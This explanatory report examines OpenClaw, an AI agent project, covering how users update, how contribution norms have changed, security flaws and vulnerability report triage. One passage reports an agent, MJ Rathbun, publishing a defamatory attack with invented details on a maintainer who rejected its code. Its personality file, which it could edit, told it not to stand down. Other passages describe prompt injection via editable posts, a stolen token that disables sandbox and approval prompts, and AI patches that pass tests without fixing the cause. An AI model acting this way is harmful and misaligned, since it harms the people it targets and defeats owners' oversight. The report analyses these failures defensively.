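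In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern over a full year. Ollama runs language models on a user's own machine, and many owners accidentally leave it reachable from the internet. The researchers scanned for it daily and tracked outdated installations after five security fixes. By the end, between 0.43% and 2.90% of them had upgraded at the same address, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. For one flaw, the vulnerable share of all installations still fell from 61% to 41% in two months, almost entirely because outdated installations disappeared and new ones ran later versions.

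Some owners may have upgraded and then changed address, in which case the researchers would have counted their installations as gone. But among installations that kept the same address, the upgrade rate was at most about 8%. A falling share of vulnerable machines is therefore poor evidence that people are installing fixes.

Turnover also strengthens the case for fast fixes at a project that is still growing. Most of OpenClaw's eventual users had not installed it by the end of January, so a fix published that week protected them as long as they installed a current version. Not everyone does, and for each fix they followed, Xu and colleagues saw between 882 and 1,796 new addresses appear with versions older than the fix. Another study in the Lightning review found that a vendor's patching speed matters more than how promptly its users update, which makes sense where vendors take months. But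 OpenClaw's maintainers had already released some fixes in a day, so almost all the remaining delay for those flaws came from users.

### Why people put off updating, and the extended-stable releases

Users have sensible reasons to delay updates. OpenClaw 2.0 moved every saved conversation into a database, and Pogorelec (2026) advised readers to make a verified backup first in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. Anyone who later went back to an older version would have to restore archived files, and conversations from after the upgrade would not appear. A cautious owner might well wait a few weeks to install such an update, and would go without any security fixes in it until then.

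Automatic updates deliver fixes without the wait, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that most coding agents either update themselves or press users hard to update. But automatic updates deliver mistakes just as quickly. An automatic update to version 0.1.5 could have raised a Qwen Code user's bill by 50% overnight.

Fast development doesn't guarantee frequent stable releases, either. OpenClaw (2026) released version 2026.7.1 on 13 July (the last part of the version number no longer stood for the day of the month) and version 2.0, formally 2026.8.1, on 30 August. In between, the release-tracking page *npm openclaw 2026.2.24* listed the seventh beta of version 2026.7.2. A user who wanted only stable versions could apparently have waited up to seven weeks for a fix that developers had already written, because it was due to be released together with thousands of unrelated changes.

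The project has responded by publishing some fixes separately from other changes. OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS* announced monthly "extended-stable" releases, which add only security and reliability fixes from later versions to an existing one. The first, 2026.6.33, was based on 2026.6.11, and a follow-up had appeared by August. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that fixes from an outside audit went into both version 2.0 and the extended-stable version 2026.7.33. Cautious users could therefore get those fixes without moving their conversations into a new database.

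In other software projects, long-term support (LTS) usually means years of fixes. OpenClaw promises at least one month, and its maintainers describe the new releases only as a step "closer" to LTS. Users of these releases are always a few weeks behind the newest code, which gives other people time to find the worst mistakes. But when support for a month's release line ends, they have to move to the next one, which adds a month of new features.

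Users of the extended-stable channel also have to do more than its name suggests. According to OpenClaw's *Release channels*, an installation on the channel never applies updates automatically, though it may show that one exists. Users have to run a second command to stay on the channel, because the basic install command doesn't keep them there. The channel also doesn't cover the phone and desktop apps. These choices suit a company with an administrator who tests each update before installing it, but an owner who set the agent up from a video and forgot about it would probably be safer with automatic updates.

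Longer support would take time the maintainers are already short of, because someone has to adapt and test each fix for every supported version. They could at least check whether users install the fixes. Unless the owner turns it off, a daily update check sends OpenClaw the installation's version number, and the project keeps these records for three months. Extended-stable versions have their own range of numbers, so the maintainers could count how many installations follow the channel and how many have each fix a week after its release.

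## What happens to contribution norms when agents write the code?

A maintainer who can't read every pull request has to guess which ones deserve the time. The guess used to be easier because a contributor had to find the right part of the code, write a change that ran, and explain it. People with only a passing interest usually gave up before submitting anything. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes this friction as a filter for engagement, though not for quality, that also shut out people with good ideas.

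Several open-source customs relied on the effort it took to write a patch. Maintainers assumed that contributors understood their own patches, because it was hard to write a working one otherwise. They reviewed weak patches from newcomers, even when it would have been quicker to write the change themselves, because a beginner who had got that far might stay. They also gave more authority to people whose patches were consistently good. An attacker could fake such a record, but it took patience. In the best-known case, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the compression library xz Utils for about two years, became a maintainer and planted a backdoor in 2024.

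*You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) treats a contributor's effort as a signal that the patch was probably worth reading and the person was probably worth teaching. An agent weakens both inferences, because it can write the patch, the description, the tests and the replies to the reviewer. The patch may still be good, but a reviewer's explanation teaches nobody if the contributor pastes it straight into a chatbot. The developers of the programming language Zig ban AI assistance largely for this reason. GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month* quotes a maintainer who asked how much time to spend on something the contributor had spent no time on.

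### "Prompt requests" and borrowed reputations

Steinberger told GitHub that he now calls pull requests to OpenClaw "prompt requests." The name fits contributions where the person's part was to instruct an agent. Josh Lehman, another maintainer, described contributors with several hundred pull requests each, who ran "automated software factories" that searched everything they could for issues. People working this way may never have run into the problems they claim to fix.

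Some people copied other contributors' pull requests. OpenClaw displayed badges showing how many of a person's changes the maintainers had merged, and the maintainers treated a high count as a reason for trust. According to Vincent Koc, the foundation's chief architect, the copiers were trying to raise their counts. The maintainers then had to work out which of two near-identical requests was the original. The maintainers don't describe anyone using an inflated count to get malicious code merged, so the harm they report is lost time. But the badge had become easy to earn, and an attacker would also want a high count to gain the maintainers' trust.

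The maintainers now look for other evidence. Steinberger asks contributors for the transcript of their conversation with the agent, to see how they arrived at the change, and for screenshots to prove they tested it. He doesn't mind who typed the code, but says "we care if you actually thought about this feature." A transcript is more informative than a merge count because it can show whether the contributor questioned the agent's first answer. But it takes time to read, and an agent could invent a convincing one.

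When a submission has a good idea and poor code, OpenClaw's maintainers often rewrite the code themselves. Lehman said this was the first project where he had seen that become normal. Rewriting the code avoids several rounds of comments and lets in people who could never have met the old standard. Koc said that "a good proportion" of the merged first-time pull requests came from people who aren't developers and had a specific problem to solve, though he gave no figure. These contributors understand what they need but rely on the maintainers to understand the code. This puts more work on the maintainers, who can do it for only a small part of the queue.

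Useful work can still earn trust at OpenClaw. Koc got Steinberger's attention by working on security after other approaches had failed. Brad Groux, who describes himself as "a Microsoft guy", went looking for a Microsoft Teams plugin, and Val Alexander began by answering people's questions in voice chat. Finding gaps in the project and taking responsibility for them is much harder to fake than a number on a badge, and all three became maintainers this way.

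### An agent with no visible owner

In all these cases, a maintainer could at least question the contributor and expect a person to be responsible for the answer. In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw, submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because matplotlib requires a human who can show that they understand any new code.

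As Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then searched his past contributions and personal information and published an attack on him of about 1,100 words. The post accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened by AI, and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised, but it kept submitting changes to other projects.

The agent's post was right that Shambaugh had closed the request because of a policy, not a fault in the code, but it left out the policy's purpose. Matplotlib's maintainers had marked the task as a "good first issue", a label for tasks they set aside for beginners. Shambaugh explained in a follow-up post that he had spent longer describing and measuring the problem than he would have needed to fix it. He wanted to give a new programmer something real to learn on, and he considered that effort wasted on an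 agent that wouldn't be around later. The maintainers afterwards decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have merged the change from anyone.

The agent's operator left it running for six days after the attack and later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh published the operator's statement, which describes a "social experiment". The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, open pull requests and blog about its work. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

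The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claims to have told the agent only to "act more professional" once complaints arrived. The operator's statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the operator probably left out a "not", since they deny giving such orders in the rest of the passage. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to "stand down" when it was right. OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator doesn't know when the line about standing down appeared.

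Shambaugh, the target of the post, puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published it without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. The best evidence against a pretender is the account's activity record. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. The 75% is still an informed guess, because the record can't rule out a private instruction from the operator, nobody else has seen the messages between the operator and the agent, and the operator had an obvious reason to play down their own part.

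Even by the operator's own telling, a person sent an agent into strangers' projects and told it to answer the maintainers by itself. Open-source projects usually discipline people through bans or damage to their reputation. Neither would have affected this operator much, since the agent had separate accounts and nobody knew who owned it. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down but had no way to compel it. The agent's GitHub account then became inactive.

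The attack didn't get the code merged, but it persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its post without reading his. His estimate was informal, but it suggests that refusing an agent could hurt a maintainer with less time or experience.

### Projects where outsiders no longer write code

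Some maintainers have responded by restricting who may submit code. In *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, Robles and German (2026) call a project a *stewardship community* if a small core writes the code while everyone else reports problems, tests and discusses. The maintainers they describe use AI heavily themselves. A maintainer who already understands a problem can direct an agent to fix it, which may take less time than checking a stranger's fix. Robles and German argue this without measuring it, but Shambaugh's beginner task is consistent with their argument, since the fix was quick and accepting outside code was worthwhile mainly because it would benefit the person who wrote it.

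| Project | Who may submit code | What others can contribute | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghostty, a terminal program | People a maintainer has vouched for | Issues, discussion, requests to be vouched for | AI has made poor but plausible patches too easy to produce |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | People OpenAI invites, or nobody | Bug reports, analysis of causes, feature requests | Outsiders lack knowledge of the whole system |
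| Ladybird, a web browser | Maintainers only | Bug reports, testing, design discussion, security reports | The people who add code must answer for it |

Ghostty has the loosest rule of the three. A newcomer describes the proposed change in their own words, and if a maintainer approves, the newcomer may submit that change and later ones. Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from anyone else. Its founder, Mitchell Hashimoto, who posts as mitchellh, released the system as a tool called Vouch so that other projects could use it. Projects can also "denounce" a user, which blocks them. The policy Ghostty (2026) adopted in January is explicitly "not an anti-AI stance", and many of the project's maintainers use AI every day.

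Vouching saves time because maintainers judge a person once, on a short message, before there is any code to read. An agent could write that message. Ghostty forbids this, but a maintainer can only judge by how the text reads. Someone as patient as Jia Tan would probably be approved.

Robles and German describe Codex's move from open to invitation-only contributions. In another, stricter version of the contributing guide, OpenAI refuses all outside code and pull requests. Either way, OpenAI employs engineers to write the code and can hire more.

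Ladybird's change was the most abrupt. On 5 June 2026, *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* (Kling, 2026) announced that the project would close every open public pull request and accept no more, nor would it take patches by email or through forks. Andreas Kling, who leads the project, wrote that a substantial patch used to imply substantial effort, which was a reasonable sign of good faith until AI changed how much effort a patch takes. On security, he argued that a browser runs material from the entire internet on its user's machine, so an attacker needs to get only one disguised flaw past review.

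OpenClaw agents read material from strangers too, yet the project has stayed open to outside code. Ladybird made its change before its first alpha release, when few people depended on it, whereas OpenClaw already had hundreds of thousands of installations by March. Refusing outside code would have removed one route for malicious code and freed reviewers for other work. But it would also have shut out the non-developers whom OpenClaw's maintainers welcomed, and Koc and Groux might never have joined. Somebody would still have had to check the code that the maintainers' own agents write.

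Robles and German worry most about succession. People have traditionally become maintainers by submitting changes and learning from the reviews, but in a closed project that route is no longer open to everyone. Existing members have to choose newcomers, and they may choose people much like themselves. Users also can no longer improve the chances of a feature the core team doesn't care about by writing it themselves. Meanwhile, one or two maintainers with good agents can keep a project looking busy until one of them leaves.

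These predictions concern projects that changed their rules only recently, and Robles and German expect the effects to take years to appear. Alexander's route into OpenClaw shows that a project can also find maintainers among people who help users. Even so, volunteer projects will probably suffer most. OpenAI can advertise a job when an engineer leaves, but a volunteer project has to recruit from the people around it, and it also has the strongest reason to cut its reviewing. Robles and German want closed projects to train successors deliberately, but don't recommend that they reopen to outside contributions.

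### GitHub's new limits

Until 2026, a maintainer on GitHub could ignore or close unwanted pull requests but had no lasting way to stop them from arriving. In February, GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced two settings. One turns pull requests off completely, and the other lets only people with write access open them. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) describes a milder option added in June, which lets maintainers cap how many pull requests each outsider has open at a time and exempt people they trust. By the end of June, maintainers could also restrict who opens issues. In August, GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) announced that an organisation could apply the cap to all its projects at once.

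Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) reports that one developer called the February switches "anti-OSS" and wanted GitHub to detect and block agents instead of shutting out new people. Others replied that maintainers had always been free to refuse contributions and had been requesting such a switch for years. Maintainers do have that right, but the objector had a point about newcomers. GitHub itself acknowledges that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith.

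The cap works well against a contributor with hundreds of open pull requests. It also makes people choose which of their changes matter most before a maintainer sees any of them. It does much less to limit the total when many people contribute. OpenClaw had more than 1,800 contributors by late April, and a cap of five each would still allow 9,000 open requests. Drafts don't count towards the limit, and a contributor whose requests are answered quickly can keep sending more.

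In GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, maintainers of AutoGPT, Homebrew and OpenClaw all welcome the limits. AutoGPT's Nicholas Tindle says they have "helped us want to review pull requests again". Koc says OpenClaw previously had to build its own bots to fight spam. GitHub chose these quotations to promote its feature and gives no figures for backlogs or review times before and after the limits were introduced.

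The cap would not have stopped MJ Rathbun, because the agent submitted changes to many projects rather than flooding one. GitHub says it is exploring limits that work across projects. Restricting pull requests to people with write access would have stopped the agent, but it would also have excluded the beginner for whom Shambaugh had written up the task.

GitHub also plans to exempt some contributors from the cap automatically, and one signal it is considering is a previously merged pull request in the same project. People at OpenClaw were copying each other's work to get one. An agent could fix a spelling mistake, get the change merged and then submit without limit. A maintainer's own list of trusted people takes more effort to keep up but is harder to game.

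### How quickly projects rewrote their rules

Most of the new rules are less than a year old. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) tracks 92 files devoted entirely to a project's AI policy. Maintainers created 8 of them in 2025 and 84 in 2026, and had already revised about half. But Hora and colleagues found an AI policy of any kind in only 245 of the 2,000 popular GitHub projects they searched, or about one in eight.

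Few of these policies ban AI. After adding 36 well-known projects and organisations, Hora and colleagues had 281 policies. Of these, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbade it. Robles and German counted 42 bans among 209 projects, or 20%. They drew partly on a list that volunteers had compiled around this debate, and 36% of the projects on that list banned AI. The categories are also imprecise. Robles and German quote Ghostty among the projects that prohibit AI, though its maintainers use AI daily.

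The expectation that contributors understand their patches has survived best, because projects that once assumed it now require it in writing. All 34 projects that Robles and German classed as regulating AI have this requirement. About two thirds of the policies in the larger sample require substantial human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code. Nearly half require contributors to disclose their use of AI, but from this a maintainer learns only that someone used a tool, not whether they understood the result. Several projects that accept AI-written code, including NumPy, refuse AI-written issue descriptions. Tests can catch bad code, but someone has to spend time trying to reproduce a reported bug before finding that it doesn't exist.

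Projects have done less to protect the teaching of newcomers. Only 17 of the 209 projects distinguish new contributors from regular ones, and six reserve beginner tasks for learners. Among the 42 projects with bans, 34 cite the burden on maintainers and 14 cite learning. Maintainers with a long queue will naturally deal with the burden first, because they feel it every day but won't feel the lack of a successor until years later.

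The practice of trusting contributors based on how many of their changes have been merged has fared worst. OpenClaw's contributors were gaming the count within the project's first six months, and Ghostty and Ladybird no longer let strangers build a record simply by sending patches. Projects are replacing the count with personal judgement, through vouching, invitations or a closed team. Personal judgement is harder to fake but slower, so it suits a project with a handful of newcomers a week better than one with hundreds.

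Enforcement remains crude. Hora and colleagues recorded 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI submissions. Almost half were aggressive closures of pull requests, and about a fifth were bans or blocks. Both happen after the work is submitted, and a person with an anonymous agent can return under another name. Matplotlib already had its rule when MJ Rathbun arrived, which let Shambaugh close the request without a long review, but he still spent hours that week answering what the agent wrote about him.

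## Which flaws got through, and would earlier review have caught them?

Rules about who may contribute can't remove mistakes already in a project's code, and agent projects had many of these in early 2026. A few would have taken minutes to find, while others needed experts with good tools. A lone maintainer can spare an afternoon for a checklist but not weeks for an audit, so it matters how many failures a checklist would have prevented.

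### A database open to everyone

Moltbook, a separate project from OpenClaw, is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. Its founder said that AI wrote all of its code. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors. Within minutes, they found that anyone could read and change the site's entire database, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*.

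Moltbook stored its data on Supabase, a database hosting service. Websites built on Supabase send a database key to every visitor's browser. This is safe as long as the developer sets up row-level security, which controls which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook's developer hadn't set it up, so the public key worked like an administrator's.

Anyone who used the key could get 1.5 million access tokens for agents' accounts, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some conversations contained working credentials for other services, such as OpenAI. The 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, so many fewer owners than agents were at risk.

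Strangers could also edit any post. Agents read those posts, so an attacker could have planted a prompt injection in a popular one and reached thousands of agents at once. Wiz doesn't report that anyone did. But another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same flaw independently, and an attacker could have done so just as easily.

Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC, and Moltbook's team finished the last repair at 01:00, just under three hours later. The work was quick but took four rounds. The team first closed the tables that held agents' and owners' details, then the private messages and votes. Wiz then found that it could still edit posts. After the team fixed that, Wiz found more open tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses. A single checklist item, requiring someone to log out and then try to read and change every table, would have covered all four rounds. Wiz would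 also like AI coding tools to turn on row-level security by default, which would protect developers who don't know they need it.

### A link that gave away the access token

CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in OpenClaw itself, was harder to spot. Owners can control their agent through a web page called the Control UI, which connects to the gateway and uses a stored access token to prove who they are. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, then connected to that address and sent the token without asking. An owner who clicked a malicious link could therefore give a stranger control of the agent. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

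Many owners had set the gateway to accept connections only from their own computer. This didn't protect them, because a malicious page open in their browser could connect to the gateway from that same computer. Browsers normally restrict what one website can do to another, but for WebSockets, the type of connection OpenClaw uses, they leave it to the receiving program to check which site is connecting. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) reports that the gateway made no such check. A thief who had the token could also use it to turn off the sandbox and the prompts that ask an owner to approve a command.

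The security company Ethiack found the flaw first. According to the company's timeline in *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026), its automated tester found it on 26 January in about an hour and 40 minutes. Ethiack told the maintainers that evening, and they fixed the main code on 28 January, about 51 hours after the report. (Admin By Request's figure of less than 24 hours may count from depthfirst's separate report.) The fix reached users in version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026).

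The official record, NIST's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), followed on 1 February. GitHub published the advisory in its database a day later, according to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026). University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) gives 3 February as the date of first public disclosure, but Branquinho's post, which links to working attack code, is dated 29 January. If the post's date and the release date are both right, attackers could study the flaw a day before most users could install the fix. As of 4 February, the university knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation.

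A reviewer who read one file at a time could easily have missed this. One file accepted an address, another opened a connection and a third sent the token, and depthfirst considers each step safe by itself. A reviewer who traced the token through the whole program, asking where it could go and who chose the destination, would probably have found the problem in an afternoon. The program also didn't check which website was connecting, a simpler flaw that belongs on the review checklist for any program that accepts WebSockets.

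After the fix, the Control UI prompts the owner to confirm before it connects to a new gateway. This stops the silent theft, but the owner still has to recognise a strange address.

### 470 advisories and one repeated mistake

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 by the part of OpenClaw they affected.

| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | Advisories | Share |
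|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Passes messages and commands between the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | Receive messages from chat services and check the sender | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | Decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools | Handle files, the browser and other actions | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | Limits what a command can reach | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Add features written by others | 28 | 6.0% |
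| Text given to the model | Combines instructions, memory and outside material | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway also had the largest number of serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. Malicious skills are a separate problem, since a skill can do harm without any flaw in OpenClaw's code.

Most of these flaws are familiar software mistakes. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) also traces many vulnerabilities in agents generally to weaknesses long known from older systems. Only 11 of OpenClaw's advisories concern the text given to the model, though the number would be higher if the project counted prompt injection by itself as a vulnerability.

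Suwansathit and colleagues find that many of the listed flaws arose because each part of OpenClaw had its own rules for whom to trust. The chat adapters are the clearest case, because the developers of each of the 15 wrote their own sender check. In 13 advisories, the check relied on a name the sender could change, although the chat service also supplied a permanent ID. On Nextcloud Talk, for example, anyone could take the name of a permitted person, and on Telegram, a stranger could claim a username that its owner had given up. One shared identity check would have prevented all 13 flaws.

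OpenClaw's automated tests did not detect the flaw. One Telegram test checked that the agent accepted a permitted username, so passing it showed only that the code worked as its developers intended. When the maintainers fixed the flaw, they had to change the test to expect a refusal.

The command policy compared the text of each command with a list of permitted commands, but the shell, the program that runs commands, interprets that text by its own rules, so a command that looked permitted could do something else. Between 22 and 24 February, the maintainers fixed three such gaps, each with a different cause. Finding every gap one at a time could take years. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest running permitted programs without a shell, which would prevent all mistakes of this kind.

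The sandbox relied on Docker, a tool for isolating programs. OpenClaw passed its sandbox settings to Docker without checking them, so anyone who could influence the settings could weaken the isolation. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed only six, because the developers had never written a check.

The evidence for a common cause is strongest for the early advisories. Suwansathit and colleagues focus most of their close reading on 190 advisories from February, and they examine in detail only 35 of the 119 advisories for messaging channels. Flaws reported later may have had other causes. The total also includes several advisories for a single design mistake.

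Writing for OpenClaw, Steinberger objects instead that most of the security work addresses threats from shared use, which most owners never face. Some of the 470 advisories probably matter little to someone using an agent alone. But CVE-2026-25253 did matter to solo users, since exploiting it required only an owner, a browser and a malicious link.

### Why one repair leaves other routes open

Suwansathit and colleagues describe two moderate flaws that combined into a serious one, letting an attacker go through the gateway to run commands on the owner's machine. The first was much like CVE-2026-25253, whose advisory they cite. An outsider who could influence the agent could also influence which gateway it contacted, and so obtain the access token. The second flaw let anyone with the token change the list of approved commands.

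The maintainers fixed both, which closed that route. If they had fixed only the leak, the next leak would have been just as dangerous. Suppose a program has five ways to leak a token and four ways to misuse one, which gives an attacker 20 combinations. Fixing one leak still leaves 16. But if every misuse depends on the token's power to change security settings, removing that power blocks all 20.

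Suwansathit and colleagues therefore want one central check based on who started a request and exactly what the request would do. Reviewers could also concentrate their effort there. But a mistake in the check would affect everything that depends on it, and moving a fast-changing program onto it would be a large job.

AI-written fixes may worsen the problem of partial repairs. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, researchers at the password-manager company 1Password, had ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious vulnerabilities in real software. Their paper, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, reports that the models often repaired only some of the vulnerable paths and that some patches passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. The researchers chose complex flaws, and newer models may do better, but a maintainer who relies on a passing test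 could close a report too early.

### What the outside audit found

In September 2026, OpenClaw published "OpenClaw Completes Security Audit Through OpenAI's Patch the Planet Initiative", a recap of an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's AI-written summary of the recap lists 24 confirmed flaws: 2 high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. The auditors used AI to help search for flaws, and human experts then reviewed the results. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes this review as a way to avoid giving maintainers more reports to sort.

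Several flaws involved permissions that changed or disappeared during a task. When one part of an agent passed a request to another, the limits on the first part didn't always apply to the second. Some code used several internal names for the same thing and so treated it inconsistently. In other cases, OpenClaw checked one resource or action and then used a different one. The auditors also found that long-running tasks need repeated permission checks. If an owner withdraws access to a folder at noon, an agent that started work at eleven should lose access immediately.

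About 45% of the gateway advisories in the spring were critical or high severity, against 8% of the audit's findings. This difference doesn't establish that OpenClaw had become much safer, because the 470 advisories came from many people over 75 days, while a single firm did the audit. According to Trail of Bits, the usual Patch the Planet review is one engineer working on a project for a week. A smaller team with less time will find fewer flaws even if the code hasn't improved.

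The auditors also examined different code, because the maintainers had by then fixed hundreds of known flaws and added a lot of new code. The maintainers had also written down what they count as a vulnerability, so some problems that might have received an advisory in February would no longer qualify. Severity ratings depend on similar judgements about what an attacker can already do.

A total of 24 also does not mean that few flaws remain. Trail of Bits quotes one maintainer whose project had been audited the previous year and who had received countless reports from people running AI tools. Patch the Planet still found nine new vulnerabilities in that project in four days.

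The kinds of flaws found provide weak evidence of progress. The recurring problems ClawBeat lists are subtler than a sender check based on display names, which auditors would presumably have reported if they had come across it. A better test would have the same auditors spend the same amount of time on the February and August versions, using the same definition of a vulnerability.

### How much review each failure needed

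Ordinary scanners would have missed most of these flaws. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* tested two of them, Semgrep and CodeQL, on 217 OpenClaw advisories. Semgrep flagged 21.7% of the flaws and CodeQL flagged 13.8%. With rules written for agents, those figures rose to 66.8% and 75.1%. The researchers derived the rules from 229 earlier OpenClaw advisories, so nobody could have used them before the first flaws were found. The rules also raised many false alarms on current code, which people had to sort through.

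AI tools that analyse how a program works were more promising. Ethiack's tool found CVE-2026-25253 before most people had heard of OpenClaw. AISLE, another security company, says its automated system took a couple of weeks to find the flaws described in 15 of the first 73 advisories. Steinberger could in principle have run such a tool before the January rush, though he would still have had to confirm and fix what it found.

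| Least review that would probably have worked | Failures |
|---|---|
| A short checklist | Moltbook's open database; sender checks based on changeable names; messages accepted without proof that they came from the chat service; the gateway's failure to check which website was connecting |
| A design review | A token that could leak and also turn off protections; unchecked sandbox settings; a command policy based on text; messages from other agents stored as if the owner had typed them |
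| Long expert work | Individual ways around the command policy; permissions lost between the steps of a task; access that continues after its withdrawal |

These judgements benefit from hindsight, as a checklist is easy to write once the flaw is known. But the checklist items were already standard advice. Supabase recommended row-level security, and the chat services documented which IDs were permanent. Design reviews would have been less certain to catch the flaws, because a reviewer might have asked good questions and still missed the token's route through three files.

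Nobody has sorted all 470 advisories this way, so the share that a checklist would have prevented is unknown. Among the 35 chat-adapter advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues read closely, 23 involved a changeable name or a failure to verify where a message came from. Asking about both problems for 15 adapters, at 15 minutes per adapter, would have taken less than four hours.

Maintainers would have to ask the same questions about every new adapter, and with hundreds of pull requests arriving each day, they would eventually forget. If every adapter had to use the same identity check, they would only need to confirm that each new one used it.

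## How are flaws reported, and how many reports are real?

Each of OpenClaw's advisories began as a report that a maintainer had to read, and the maintainers read even more that they rejected. They have to sort the reports before they can fix anything.

### From an anonymous phone call to an advisory

One OpenClaw extension lets people talk to the agent by phone. It is supposed to check each caller's number and answer only callers the owner has approved. In February 2026, AISLE announced that it had found a flaw in this check, which compared only the ends of phone numbers and accepted a blank one. Anyone who withheld their number could therefore reach the agent and use its tools.

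Someone who finds a flaw like this files a report on GitHub that only they and the maintainers can read. A maintainer then tries to reproduce the problem, in this case by setting up the extension and calling it from a withheld number. If the agent answers, the maintainer decides whether that violates one of the project's security guarantees and how urgent the flaw is. The flaw AISLE reported was easy to judge because it let strangers give the agent orders. It scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity.

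Somebody then writes a fix, checks that it still lets approved callers through, and looks for the same mistake elsewhere. Once the fix is released, the maintainers publish an advisory that names the affected versions and credits the finder. AISLE says it also fixed the flaws it reported, which would have saved the maintainers some work, though they still had to check the patches.

GitHub reviews an advisory before sending automatic warnings to projects that use the affected package. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) found that recent advisories waited about three weeks on average for this review. Advisories that start on GitHub, as OpenClaw's do, usually wait less time than those that start in the US government's vulnerability database.

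A volunteer team tends to run short of time early in the process of handling reports, because somebody has to read and test every one, including the bad ones. The data-transfer tool curl, which has perhaps 30 billion installations, had a manageable load. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that seven experienced maintainers received three or four reports a week, and that on average one of them replied within an hour. A few months later, OpenClaw was receiving more than 20 times as many reports.

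### 1,309 reports in 111 days

Steinberger published the project's totals for 10 January to 30 April 2026 on the OpenClaw site.

| Severity claimed | Reports | Published as advisories | Closed as invalid | Neither | Share published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 109 | 14 | 95 | 0 | 13% |
| Everything else | 1,200 | 521 | 651 | 28 | 43% |
| All | 1,309 | 535 | 746 | 28 | 41% |

That is about 12 reports a day. Steinberger used to drop everything when a report came in. He found this annoying when it happened five times a year, and he writes that doing it fifteen times a day "breaks the process".

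If a maintainer needs half an hour to dismiss a bad report and four hours to take a real one from reproduction to advisory, the bad reports would have taken 373 hours and the real ones 2,140. That is about 23 hours of work a day for 16 weeks, which three people could barely have managed by working eight hours every day. The bad reports would have made up only 15% of the work, so even a perfect filter for them would have left most of it in place. But bad reports marked critical are a greater burden than the time spent on them, because a maintainer can't leave a possible emergency until the weekend.

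Steinberger says that the number of incoming reports had dropped significantly by the end of April. But the project still published about 67 more advisories in the first half of May, roughly the same pace as before. Segal and colleagues found 629 OpenClaw advisories in GitHub's reviewed database by 23 September, only 27 more than the project itself had published by mid-May. This is consistent with a later decline, although GitHub may not have reviewed every advisory.

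The 41% figure is based on the project's own assessment of reports about its software. The maintainers know the software better than anyone, but they also look better when they accept fewer reports as valid. Steinberger doesn't break down the 746 rejections, which could include invented flaws, duplicates, harmless bugs and real dangers that the project has decided not to treat as vulnerabilities.

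Outsiders can't easily check how many reports are real, because GitHub's private reporting system gives maintainers no way to publish a rejected report. Stenberg listed this among the system's faults in *curl security moves again* (2026). His own project, curl, publishes every report after dealing with it, including the wrong ones.

A reporter who disagrees with a project can also ask for an outside ruling. One reporter found that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address that began with a dot. The curl team fixed the bug but refused to issue a CVE, because such addresses don't work on the ordinary internet. As Stenberg recounts in *a CVE dispute* (2026), the reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that helps run the CVE system. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times and, more than four months after the appeal, agreed with the refusal.

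Nobody could put all 746 rejected reports through that process, but OpenClaw could ask an outside expert to judge a random sample of 50. If five of those described real vulnerabilities, about 75 of the 746 probably would.

### One trusted person per agent

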